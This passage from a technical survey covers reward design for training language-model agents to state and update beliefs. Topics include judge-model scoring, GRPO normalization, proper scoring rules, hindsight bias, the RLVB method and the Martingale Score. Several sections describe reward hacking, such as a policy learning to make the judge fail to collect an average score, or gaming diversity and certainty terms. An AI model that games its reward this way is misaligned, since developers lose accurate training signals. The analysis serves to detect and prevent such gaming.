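The extra calls show which of the belief model's updates were good. Suppose one run has nine perfect updates and one absurd one, for an average tracking score of 0.9, and a second run has ten decent updates that score 0.85 each. If the average is the only reward, the first run earns more, and training makes the absurd update more likely along with the nine good ones. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training models to act as caregivers for people with dementia, gives a more worrying example, in which a conversation that scores 8 for reaching its goal but contains a safety violation could outrank a safe conversation that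 scores 5.

A compromise is to judge once, at the end of a run, but score each stage separately. *RubricEM* (2026) has the judge read the whole run and return all the stage scores in a single call. For 32 questions with eight runs each, this takes 256 scoring calls, plus 32 calls to write the grading criteria. The drawback for belief-updating is that the judge has seen how the run ended, so it may penalize an early belief that was reasonable given the evidence at the time. To avoid this, a developer can show the judge only what the policy had seen by the turn being scored.

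A judge model can evaluate each turn before the run ends. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, compares judging after each run with judging during the run. Apart from the time needed to run the model and its environment, most of the delay came from training waiting for the judge.

### Weighting the terms

The four terms inside Agent-BRACE's brackets have equal weights, but their influence on training can differ. Training compares responses, so a term matters only as far as it varies between them. In the pantry example, winning or losing changes the reward by 0.225. If the judge gives almost every update a tracking score between 0.9 and 1, tracking can change the reward by only 0.025. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning sheet music into programs, likewise notes that when rewards are added up before they are normalized, the terms with the most variance can dominate.

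Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a further loss of information, which occurs when GRPO normalizes the sum of several rewards. Suppose a task has two yes-or-no rewards and the policy writes two responses, which earn totals of either 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, though the better response met one goal in the first case and two in the second. They instead normalize each reward separately and then add the results, which doubles the advantages in the second case. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with this method and 30.2% with GRPO.

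Normalizing each reward term separately is riskier when a judge supplies one of them. If tracking scores differ only by judge noise, say between 0.98 and 1.00, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes the noise count as much as winning or losing. The developer can avoid this by dividing by a fixed number or setting a minimum for the standard deviation.

Lowering the weight of a troublesome reward term may not help much. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The models learned to be brief within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. On one of the two tests, the number of overlong answers clearly rose for both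 methods only when the weight was 0.25.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, this method raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Agent-BRACE's diversity term has the same weakness, since changing a certainty word is much easier than finding out where the key is. If diversity counted only when correctness was at least 0.9, the list with seven different words would score 0.64 instead of 0.89, below the honest list's 0.75. But a list with one bad label has a correctness of 0.93, so it would still get some reward for diversity and score 0.78. The condition would therefore remove most, but not all, of the incentive to mislabel. Dropping the diversity term and scoring each claim's probability with a proper scoring rule would remove the direct reward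 for variety.

### Format failures and failed judge calls

In Agent-BRACE, Singh and colleagues multiply the belief model's other rewards by a format score so that an invalid list earns 0, however good its contents are. This works well if the model already knows the format. Thanks to the imitation stage, the format score was about 0.98 from the first reinforcement-learning steps. A model that produced a valid list one time in ten would earn mostly zeros, and for many prompts all its responses would score the same, so it would learn nothing from them.

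The alternative is to add a format term to the other reward terms, but the model may not learn the format. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, format was worth up to 1 point, while correctness ranged from −3 to 3. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model learned to call tools about as accurately as before but produced the correct format 0% of the time. A plausible reason is that the format term had a much smaller range than the correctness term.

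A format failure should also earn less than any honest response. Zero is low enough in Agent-BRACE because none of its reward terms are negative. If honest responses can earn negative rewards, a format failure has to earn even less, like the −1 that Chai and colleagues use.

The judge can fail too, by timing out or returning something the program can't read as a score. Giving the policy a 0 then penalizes it for the judge's failure. In the pantry example, a tracking score of 0 would lower the reward from 0.81 to 0.56. The developer could instead use the batch average for the missing term.

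Giving a response the average score when the judge fails is roughly neutral if failures happen at random. But if the judge fails more often on long or confusing text, a policy that writes badly can gain by making it fail, because the average is higher than the score the response would otherwise get. It is safer to retry the call and leave the response out of the update if the judge fails again. The developer should also record which responses cause failures, since a rising failure rate may mean that the policy has learned to cause them.

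### What judging costs

The price of running a judge depends mostly on its size and the number of calls. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a baseline in which a judge scores the policy's stated beliefs at every turn. About 12,600 judge calls cost $9.80, less than a tenth of a cent each. The run used 120.1 GPU-hours, compared with 74.2 for their method, which has no judge. But the baseline also trained a second network to estimate future rewards, so the judge does not account for the whole difference.

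Running a judge on one's own hardware can require more compute. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a 117-billion-parameter judge to score every round of a web search. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs without it. The paper reports a 33% increase in time. With the extra GPU included, compute rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours.

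Developers can save money without changing what the judge assesses. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has its training judge score three criteria per call and return verdicts without explanations. The instructions and the conversation come first in the prompt, so the provider can cache them and process only the criteria afresh. The same arrangement would suit Agent-BRACE, where the judge reads the new belief state twice, once for tracking and once to extract the claims. Scoring several things in one call might introduce new errors, however, because one verdict can influence the next, so developers should compare the combined scores with separate ones before switching.

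A smaller judge saves more compute. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to verify claims by asking questions, replaced one 32-billion-parameter judge with eight judges of 400 million parameters each. Training the small judges took about 24 GPU-hours, and using them cut each training run from 240 GPU-hours to 48. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on familiar kinds of data and by about one percentage point on two unfamiliar test sets.

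## What the score measures when the judge knows the answer

Showing the judge the hidden answer prevents many factual mistakes, but it also changes what the score measures. In the cup game, a player who has lifted cups 1 and 3 and found nothing should believe that the object is under cup 2 or cup 4. Suppose it is under cup 4. The belief "cup 4" then looks better than "cup 2 or cup 4" to a judge that knows the answer, even though the player had no evidence favouring cup 4. Because of this hindsight problem, the score measures whether the belief is true, while the developer wanted to know whether the evidence supported it.

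### Why a lucky guess pays

The simplest way to score a list of possibilities against the truth is by the share of its entries that are true. Sin and colleagues, whose main example is the cup game, use this share to illustrate hindsight. The list "2 or 4" always earns 1/2, because exactly one of its two entries is true. The guess "4" earns 1 if the object is under cup 4 and 0 if it isn't. If the two cups are equally likely, the guess also averages 1/2, so the policy gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know.

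When the odds are uneven, being honest lowers the policy's reward. Suppose a faint beep from the metal detector makes cup 4 somewhat more likely than cup 2. This table, our own illustration, gives the average scores.

| Chance that the object is under cup 4 | Naming cups 2 and 4 | Naming only cup 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A list's average score is the average probability of the cups on it. Adding a less likely cup always lowers that average, so the policy does best by naming only the most likely cup, even when that cup's probability is low. If four cups had chances of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, naming the first would earn 0.30 on average and naming all four would earn 0.25. With two cups at even odds, naming one earns as much as naming both, which means the score isn't strictly proper, and it isn't proper at all because naming only the more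 likely cup earns more when the odds are 60 to 40.

Sin and colleagues argue that Agent-BRACE, by Singh and colleagues, has this flaw. That criticism is a little too harsh, because its judge also grades the certainty word and could take off half a point for an unsupported "confirmed". But a judge that knows the object is under cup 4 may still accept "confirmed".

### Using the answer without rewarding guesses

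The Brier score also depends on the truth, but when a claim has a 60% chance of being true, an honest "60%" scores better on average than a claim of certainty. A developer can therefore let the judge see the answer, as long as the judge only marks claims as true or false and the scoring rule computes the reward.

Hindsight makes the reward in any single game misleading. In six games out of ten, the object is under cup 4, and the player who claimed certainty gets a penalty of 0 while the honest player gets 0.16. In the other four, the certain player gets a penalty of 1 and the honest player gets 0.36. The honest player does worse in most games but better on average, because the difference in penalties is larger in those four games.

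GRPO can easily lose that benefit if it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the responses to a prompt say "60%", the other half say "100%", and all of them concern the same game with the same hidden cup. After the division, the half with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other half gets −1, however large the difference in reward. Responses that say "100%" then get +1 in six games out of ten and −1 in four, an average of +0.2, so training favours false certainty even though the scoring rule is strictly proper. Without the division, their average advantage is negative again.

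### Scoring actions against the evidence

Where a simulator runs the game, a program can remove hindsight altogether. The simulator knows where the object could have been and what each lift would have shown in each case, so the program can compute the exact posterior. Sin and colleagues base their method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), on that posterior. The formula is Bayes' rule applied to everything observed so far:

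*b*(*θ*) ∝ *p*₀(*θ*) × *p*(*o*₁ | *θ*, *a*₁) × *p*(*o*₂ | *θ*, *a*₁, *a*₂) × …

Here *θ* is a possible hiding place and *p*₀(*θ*) is its initial probability. The policy's actions are *a*₁, *a*₂, …, and the observations that followed them are *o*₁, *o*₂, …. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. In these tasks an observation is either possible or impossible for a given hiding place, so the program only has to rule out the places that conflict with the observations. After the first two lifts, cups 2 and 4 remain, each with probability one half.

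RLVB then scores the policy's next action. A planning program, called the teacher, looks ahead from the posterior and gives every action a probability. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the policy took. The paper's settings let us work out the reward for answering "cup 4" at this point, assuming that the policy always names one of the likeliest cups when it answers:

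1. Answering now has a 1/2 chance of being right, and the teacher values it at the logarithm of 1/2, which is −0.69.
2. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 settles the matter, so the policy can answer correctly one turn later. The delay multiplies the value by 0.98, and the logarithm of 0.98 is −0.02.
3. The teacher divides the difference, 0.67, by 0.1 and treats the result as log-odds. This makes it more than 800 times as likely to lift a cup as to answer.
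4. If it does answer, it picks either cup with equal probability. "Cup 4" therefore has a probability of about 0.0006, and the logarithm of that is −7.42.

Lifting a cup has a probability of almost 1, so its reward is almost 0. Sin and colleagues compare four possible turns at this stage of the game:

| Stated belief | Action | Share of true claims | Belief reward | Action reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
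| Cups 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | 1/2 | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| All four cups | Lift cup 2 | 1/4 | −2.64 | 0.00 | −2.64 |
| Cups 2 and 4 | Answer cup 4 | 1/2 | −0.07 | −7.42 | −7.49 |
| Cup 4 | Answer cup 4 | 1 or 0 | −9.92 | −7.42 | −17.34 |

The guess lowers the policy's score just as much when the object really is under cup 4. A player who names both cups and keeps looking has the same share of true claims, 1/2, as one who names both and guesses anyway, but their RLVB totals are −0.07 and −7.49, respectively.

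The belief reward is optional, and the main version of RLVB uses only the action reward. That version never scores the stated belief, but training still changes it, because the update makes the whole text of a turn that earns a high reward more likely.

Scoring a list against the posterior can reward a policy for including every possible answer when it is unsure which ones the evidence excludes. If the evidence leaves three of 16 possible answers, a plain logarithmic score gives −1.10 to a list of exactly those three, −2.77 to a list of all 16, and −50 to a list that omits all three. Sin and colleagues therefore added a penalty for naming excluded answers, which lowers the score for listing all 16 to −43.4.

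### How RLVB compared with a judge

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on HiddenGames, a set of seven puzzle tasks that includes the cup game. They then tested the models on new HiddenGames puzzles and on two benchmarks not used in training, Pro-Worlds and RoboQuest. In Pro-Worlds, the player identifies a picture by moving a small window over it. RoboQuest has ten tasks for a robot in a simulated kitchen.

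They also built a judge-scored baseline with nearly the same reward as Agent-BRACE, but in which one model both writes the claims and chooses the actions. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched off, sees a description of the hidden state. Training ran for 50 updates of 16 games each, without Agent-BRACE's imitation stage.

The table shows the percentage of games each version won. The untrained models also wrote down their beliefs before acting.

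| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | Judge-scored | RLVB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9 | 26.4 | 31.1 |
| HiddenGames | Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.5 | 25.9 | 36.2 |
| HiddenGames | Qwen3.5-4B | 38.1 | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.5 | 16.9 | 29.9 |
| Pro-Worlds | Qwen3-VL-4B | 18.2 | 15.1 | 28.7 |
| Pro-Worlds | Qwen3.5-4B | 23.9 | 29.1 | 32.1 |
| RoboQuest | Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.8 | 51.4 | 62.7 |
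| RoboQuest | Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.0 | 38.7 | 61.2 |
| RoboQuest | Qwen3.5-4B | 41.3 | 57.1 | 54.0 |

RLVB beat the judge-scored baseline in eight of the nine comparisons, and its average lead across all nine was 9.3 percentage points. In the compute comparison given earlier, which covers only Qwen3.5-4B, the baseline used 1.6 times as many GPU-hours as RLVB, though the RLVB runs stopped after 20 to 35 updates.

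The exception, RoboQuest with Qwen3.5-4B, looks fairly reliable. Sin and colleagues trained RLVB on that model three times with slightly different settings, and none of the runs reached the judge-scored 57.1%. RLVB's lead on Pro-Worlds with the same model is less reliable, because one of the three runs won 28.3%, below the baseline's 29.1%.

The baseline also had a higher average score across the three models on six of the 32 individual tasks. Three of those leads were less than half a percentage point, and the largest was 11.7% to 6.7%, on a puzzle about identifying a bird. RLVB's largest lead was 58.4% to 29.4%, on working out which button lights which lamp.

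We can't tell from these results how much hindsight hurt the baseline, because the methods differ in other ways. RLVB scores every decision to keep looking or to answer, whereas the baseline's judge scores only the beliefs. The baseline's decisions are rewarded only through winning or losing, so a lucky guess would earn the full reward for winning even with a perfect judge. Sin and colleagues found that 56% to 83% of the baseline's answers came before the evidence was sufficient, compared with 44% to 46% for RLVB, but the judge may not be the cause of this difference.

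Another of their experiments suggests that scoring the decisions matters a great deal. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B with the belief reward alone, which has no hindsight because it uses the exact posterior. The model won 24.6% of HiddenGames, about the same as without training, and 19.7% of RoboQuest, down from 34.0%. The judge-scored baseline did better on all three benchmarks, though it was also rewarded for winning. Removing hindsight from the belief score wasn't enough to produce RLVB's gains.

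A judge with hindsight may be better than no judge, even if its rewards sometimes favour the wrong belief. The baseline, which used such a judge, won 13.0 points more on average than the same algorithm without one. Part of that gap may come from writing down beliefs, which the judge-free version didn't do, but asking the untrained models to do so added only 3.8 points.

RLVB's inventors also built the baseline, and they had more reason to perfect their own method. Each RLVB update used about 1,300 sampled turns, while each baseline update used 16 games. An independent comparison with a carefully tuned judge would be much stronger evidence.

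### Acting on a belief and improving it

RLVB's clearest effect is on how the models act on their stated beliefs. Sin and colleagues examined the turns on which the evidence was insufficient and the model itself still named several possible answers. (On HiddenGames and Pro-Worlds, insufficient means that no answer's posterior reached 95%.) The untrained models gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 0.1% to 2.2% for the RLVB models.

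In one cup game, an untrained model wrote, before lifting any cup, that a pink cylinder was under cup 2 or cup 3, and then answered "cup 3". The trained model lifted cup 2 and found nothing, then lifted cup 1, found the cylinder, and answered correctly.

The RoboQuest part of this finding also depends on language models, because RoboQuest's beliefs are free text and it has no exact posterior. Model readers compared each belief with a successful run of the same task. In 98% of 2,595 cases, a second reader agreed with the first on whether the belief named a single answer.

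The stated beliefs did not become consistently more exact. On Pro-Worlds, the share of turns on which a model named exactly the remaining answers fell by 5 to 8 points for all three models. On HiddenGames, it fell slightly for two models and rose from 48% to 60% for Qwen3.5-4B, mainly because that model wrote fewer unreadable beliefs. When Sin and colleagues compared only situations that both the trained and untrained models had reached and where several answers were still possible, the trained models were more exact. But the trained models also continued into later positions, where they often kept naming several answers after the evidence had left only one.

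Adding the belief reward to the action reward improved the beliefs of Qwen3-VL-4B. With the same amount of training data, its share of exact beliefs rose from 39% to 57% on HiddenGames and from 60% to 82% on Pro-Worlds. But it won only 45.8% of RoboQuest games, compared with 55.5% without the belief reward. It also relied too heavily on its own beliefs. On HiddenGames turns where it named a single answer although the evidence left several, it went on to give that answer 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the belief reward. The developer therefore has to decide whether they want honest beliefs or good decisions, and measure both.

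A perfect posterior doesn't ensure that the policy reads its observations correctly. In another cup game, a trained model lifted three cups and updated its belief correctly each time. It then lifted cup 4 and saw the orange cylinder it was looking for, but mistook it for a yellow one and answered "cup 5". On HiddenGames, only 66% of the answers that the RLVB models gave with sufficient evidence were correct.

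The reward can also make a policy too cautious, because an unnecessary step lowers the reward only slightly while an early answer lowers it a lot. When Sin and colleagues generated new training games before every update, the games grew from about 5 turns to about 20. The trained model ended half of its HiddenGames tests without answering, and it was less accurate than ordinary RLVB on all three benchmarks.

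RLVB's main limit is that the training task needs known rules. The program has to list the possibilities, give each a starting probability, and calculate how likely every observation would be under each one. The cup game has only four possibilities, but a Minesweeper board of 36 squares with six mines has 1,947,792. Nobody can make such a list for the events behind a newspaper report. The trained policy can still be useful outside the simulator. On RoboQuest, which has no exact posterior, the RLVB models won 13 to 27 points more than the untrained models that wrote down their beliefs.

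### Hiding the answer from the judge

Without such a simulator, the developer can remove hindsight by showing the judge only what the policy had seen, as Agent-BRACE's tracking score does. The judge must then infer what the evidence supports, which is easy when two of four cups are empty but much harder when the evidence is a medical history or a pile of contracts.

Berti (2024), in *PM-LLM-Benchmark*, points out that a judge without a reference answer must be able to answer the question correctly as well as spot errors in someone else's answer. *JudgeLM* (2023), a paper on training language models as judges, gives an example of judges failing at an open-ended task because they lacked the relevant facts. It also warns of a mismatch when developers train a judge with reference answers and then use it without them, so hiding the answer from an existing judge might cause extra errors. Neither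 source measures how much worse a judge becomes at scoring beliefs without the reference answer, which a developer would need to know.

A mediocre judge that can't see the answer can still produce a better reward than a judge that knows the answer but uses a bad formula. Suppose the evidence supports cup 4 at 60%, but a judge without the answer estimates 80%. If the policy is rewarded for matching that estimate, it learns to say "80%", which raises its average Brier score by 0.2² = 0.04. If it is instead rewarded for the share of its claims that are true, it learns to claim certainty, which adds 0.4² = 0.16. When the policy states probabilities and the truth is available, it is still better to mark the claims against the truth and apply the Brier score, because this adds no such error on average.

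A judge that has the correct answer in its prompt may not ignore it when told to. The simulated listener in LACIE had trouble following a similar instruction. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested judges that had seen an earlier score for the text they were grading, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of that score. The test covered one model on one task, and an earlier score isn't the same as the correct answer, but the result gives little reason to trust the instruction.

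Deleting the answer from the prompt doesn't help if the judge already knows it. A judge that learned an election result from its training data still judges forecasts of that election with hindsight, so the developer should use events from after the judge's training data ends. Some tasks require the judge to check both which claims are true and whether the policy's change of belief was reasonable. The developer can run these checks in separate calls, giving the judge the answer for the first and only the evidence for the second.

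## Scoring changes of belief when the answer is unknown

Some questions have no known answer to give the judge, either because the event is months away or because the question is one that no answer key can settle, such as whether a moral argument is convincing. The judge can still estimate how confident the policy sounds at each stage of its reasoning. These estimates can reveal one kind of bad updating, which is predictable changes in confidence, because a reasoner who updates correctly can't know in advance whether the next piece of evidence will raise or lower her confidence.

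He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this idea into a number. (In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is always its present value.) A judge reads the reasoning and gives a belief between 0 and 1 for each stage. A program then fits a straight line to the changes of belief:

change = slope × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope is the Martingale Score, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs tend to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If it is negative, beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, as they do when a reasoner overreacts to one piece of evidence and then corrects for it.

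### Why a correct updater has a slope of zero

This table shows how the cup game's metal detector, with its 80% and 20% chances of a beep, should change three beliefs about cup 2.

| Belief before | Chance of a beep | Belief after a beep | Belief after silence | Average belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.8 |

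A player whose belief is at 0.8 will probably hear a beep, which raises her belief by only 0.14. Silence is less likely and lowers it by 0.30. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel.

For any evidence, the new belief equals the old belief on average. After an observation, the new belief is the probability of the claim and the observation together, divided by the probability of the observation. To average over the possible observations, we multiply each new belief by the probability of its observation, which cancels the division. The remaining joint probabilities add up to the probability of the claim, which is the old belief.

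The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of the change with the earlier belief, divided by the variance of the earlier belief. The covariance is the average of (change × earlier belief) minus the average change times the average earlier belief. Among all the cases that start at 0.8, the average change is zero, so the average of change × 0.8 is zero too. The same is true for every other starting belief, so both parts of the covariance are zero, and so is the slope. In a finite sample, the slope will only be close to zero.

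An entrenched player might instead go from 0.8 to 0.84 on average, and from 0.2 to 0.16. Her slope would be 0.08 / 0.6 = 0.13.

Someone can update incorrectly and still have a slope of zero. For example, if a player raises every belief by 0.1 whatever she sees, her updates are perfectly predictable, but they change only the constant.

A positive slope doesn't prove entrenchment either, because the argument holds only if the starting beliefs are calibrated. Suppose that when a timid player says 0.6, the object is under cup 2 in 70% of cases, and when she says 0.4, it is there in 30%. As evidence comes in, her beliefs will move on average from 0.6 towards 0.7 and from 0.4 towards 0.3, so her slope will be positive even if she handles every piece of evidence correctly.

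### Positive slopes in 51 of 54 settings

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models worked on three kinds of question:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket
- contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it
- decisions to accept or reject papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, given the abstract and the reviews

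Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It was also told to argue only for its existing belief, told to consider that it might be wrong, or given neither instruction.

With chain of thought, there were 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction. The slope was positive in 51 of them, significantly so in 48. The following averages over the six models come from the slopes that He and colleagues published for each combination.

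| Questions | Told to keep its belief | No instruction | Told to doubt its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Paper review | −0.002 | 0.086 | 0.087 |

These slopes describe a single step of reasoning. At a slope of 0.031, one step widens the gap between forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 from 0.60 to about 0.62. The increase is tiny but can add up over a long chain.

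The instructions help check the score, since a model told to argue for its existing belief should look more entrenched. It does on forecasting but not on paper review, and all three negative slopes come from the table's cell for paper review under this instruction. This is possibly because a model given the instruction starts so close to 0 or 1 that it has no room to go further. If so, the score can miss the most entrenched models.

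Debate gave different results on forecasting questions, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. He et al. also found less entrenchment in DeepSeek R1 than in the other models.

To validate the score, they compared it with accuracy. Across settings, slopes further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. For forecasting with chain of thought, their fitted line predicts a Brier score slightly below 0.25 for a model with a slope of zero, and above 0.25 for a model with a slope of 0.04. Always answering 50% would score exactly 0.25. This is some evidence against the timid-player explanation, because correcting a timid start should improve forecasts.

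He et al. describe the link as causal, but their evidence comes from regressions across settings where they did not randomly assign entrenchment. They also could not show the link for paper review, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions. ChangeMyView, where the slopes are steepest, has no right answers to test the link against.

### Could the judge have produced the slopes?

The judge in the main experiments was GPT-4o. He et al. checked it by having other models and two people assign beliefs to the same reasoning.

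| Judge | Problems | Beliefs | Correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator 1 | 20 | 195 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3,834 | 24,921 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 283 | 2,015 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 373 | 1,688 | 0.75 |
| Human evaluator 2 | 18 | 173 | 0.72 |

From this they conclude that judge bias is "highly unlikely" to explain their results. The agreement shows that GPT-4o's readings aren't arbitrary, but it can't show that bias is unlikely, because judges that share a distortion will still agree. Correlation also doesn't change when a judge stretches or shrinks the scale. A judge that reads 0.9 as 0.82 and 0.1 as 0.18, and shifts everything between in proportion, correlates perfectly with a judge that reads every belief correctly. The two people also read few problems and followed the same instructions as the models.

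Our own illustration shows how a distortion could create a slope. Suppose the judge estimates every belief as closer to 0.5 than it is, and the distortion is larger at the start, when the judge has little text to go on. Its estimate of an early belief is 0.8 times as far from 0.5 as the actual belief, and its estimate of a later one is 0.9 times as far. The policy itself updates correctly, so its actual belief doesn't change on average.

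| True belief, early and (on average) later | Early reading | Average later reading | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

The slope is 0.08 / 0.64 = +0.125, steeper than any average slope from He and colleagues' data. The policy looks entrenched only because the judge's ratings become more extreme as it reads.

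Because the slopes are per step, the judge would have to get bolder at every step to explain them. The comparison with DeepSeek V3 has about 6.5 beliefs per problem, or 5.5 changes. To produce a slope of 0.031 at each change, the factor would have to rise from 0.80 to about 0.95 over the whole problem, which is easy to believe. To produce the ChangeMyView slope of 0.100, it would have to rise from 0.55 to about 0.93, which is possible but would require the judge to be very timid at the start.

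Another distortion is likely because the judge receives all the reasoning steps at once and fills in a belief for each, so it has read the conclusion before it scores the first step. Its instructions are to consider only the current and earlier steps, but as we have seen, judges don't reliably ignore text they have been given.

Suppose hindsight moves the judge's reading of each early belief a fifth of the way towards the final belief. If two players both start at 0.5, the one who ends at 0.8 gets an early reading of 0.56, and the one who ends at 0.2 gets 0.44. Readings above one half now tend to come before rises and those below it before falls, though neither player could have known how her belief would change. If early beliefs have a variance of 0.05 and changes have a variance of 0.02, this gives a correct updater a slope of about +0.06. As with other kinds of hindsight, the remedy is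 to show the judge only the text up to the step it is scoring.

It is also unclear whose belief the judge reports. The prompt asks for the judge's own belief in the proposition, as "an independent third-party observer", and the first entry records that belief before the judge has read any of the reasoning. The slope may therefore partly describe how GPT-4o's own belief changes as it reads someone else's one-sided argument. A judge biased toward confident wording, which the next section covers, would be especially easy to sway. The score would come closer to what it is supposed to measure if the prompt asked how likely the writer seems to think the proposition is.

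The models may still have been entrenched. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of generated reasoning problems, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias almost disappeared when Qwen3-32B used extended thinking, which is consistent with the lower slopes of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. Entrenchment probably exists, but we can't estimate its size from He and colleagues' slopes.

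### Why judge noise pushes the slope down

Random errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the policy's belief stays at 0.6, and the judge reads it as 0.65. The next reading will be 0.6 on average, which looks like a fall of 0.05. If the judge had read 0.55, the next reading would look like a rise on average. Because the apparent change tends to be in the opposite direction to the first error, even a policy that updates correctly gets a negative slope.

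Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, work out the size of this error. For a correct updater and a large sample, the measured slope is

−*σ*² / (Var + *σ*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the judge's errors and Var is the variance of the true beliefs. If *σ*² = 0.002 (a typical judge error of about 0.045) and Var = 0.05, the slope is −0.002 / 0.052 = −0.038. The forecasting slopes are about the same size but positive.

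Akke and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly. They added as much random error to its beliefs as they had estimated for their judge. Over 300 simulated runs, the slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicts for that simulation. Anyone who took this slope at face value would wrongly conclude that the agent overreacts.

Their fix needs three readings in a row. Instead of using the current reading to predict the next change, it uses the previous one:

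corrected slope = Cov(next − current, previous) / Cov(current, previous)

The usual slope is biased because the current reading's error appears both in that reading and, with a minus sign, in the change. The previous reading can stand in for the current one (statisticians call such a stand-in an *instrument*) because it rises and falls with the true belief, but its own error appears in neither the current reading nor the change. In the simulation, the corrected slope was +0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to +0.007.

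Independent noise can only make a correct updater's slope negative, so it can't have produced the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and correcting for it would make them larger. Real entrenchment, an overly cautious initial belief, or a systematic distortion in the judge could have produced them, and the correction removes none of these. In the shrinkage example, where the judge keeps 0.8 of the first belief's distance from 0.5 and 0.9 of the second's, the corrected slope is still +0.125.

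The correction also assumes that the judge's errors average zero and are unrelated from one step to the next. Errors that stay the same throughout a problem cancel out of every change, so they are harmless. Most of the disagreement between GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 probably comes from these constant errors. If it were all independent noise, equally large in both judges, a correlation of 0.78 would mean that noise lowered the slopes by about 0.22. The true forecasting slope would then be around 0.3 per step, which is hard to believe.

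Akke and colleagues used the corrected score on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to find the best combination of ingredients in chemistry and biology problems. They chose a batch of experiments, received the results and then chose another batch. GPT-5-mini read the reasoning behind each batch and estimated the probability the tested model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination.

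The corrected slopes were negative at every step, whether or not the prompt named the real chemicals. The models overreacted to new data, and their beliefs moved about three times as far on the first update as on later ones.

A further check, which compares how far beliefs move, in squared distance, with how much uncertainty disappears, gave the same result. For a correct updater, the two are equal on average. When the beep moves a player from 50–50 between two cups to 80–20, the squared movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Uncertainty, measured as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, falls from 0.50 to 0.32, which is also 0.18. If her belief then swung back to 50–50, the total movement would be 0.36 with no net reduction in uncertainty. Noise inflates this measure too, but the models' beliefs still moved too much after Akke and colleagues corrected for it.

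This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found. Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they have only their own reasoning and overreact when they receive data. That is plausible, but the judges' tasks also differed. GPT-5-mini read one step at a time, so a later conclusion could not have influenced how it read an earlier step. We can't tell from the two studies how much of the reversal comes from the data and how much from the judging.

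Akke and colleagues also have a better check on their judge than agreement with other judges. They inferred a second set of beliefs from the experiments each model chose, and these correlated with the judge's readings at 0.76 across more than 670,000 beliefs. The judge had access to the chosen experiments, which must have helped. But it often gave substantial probability to ingredients that the model hadn't chosen, so it wasn't just copying the model's choices.

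### Could the score be a reward?

Training a policy to bring its slope to zero is difficult because the slope can only be measured across a batch of responses, just as calibration can only be measured across many forecasts. If every response in the batch received the batch's score, all the group-relative advantages would be zero. Computing a separate slope for each prompt doesn't help much, because estimating a slope requires different starting beliefs, and responses to the same question tend to start from similar ones.

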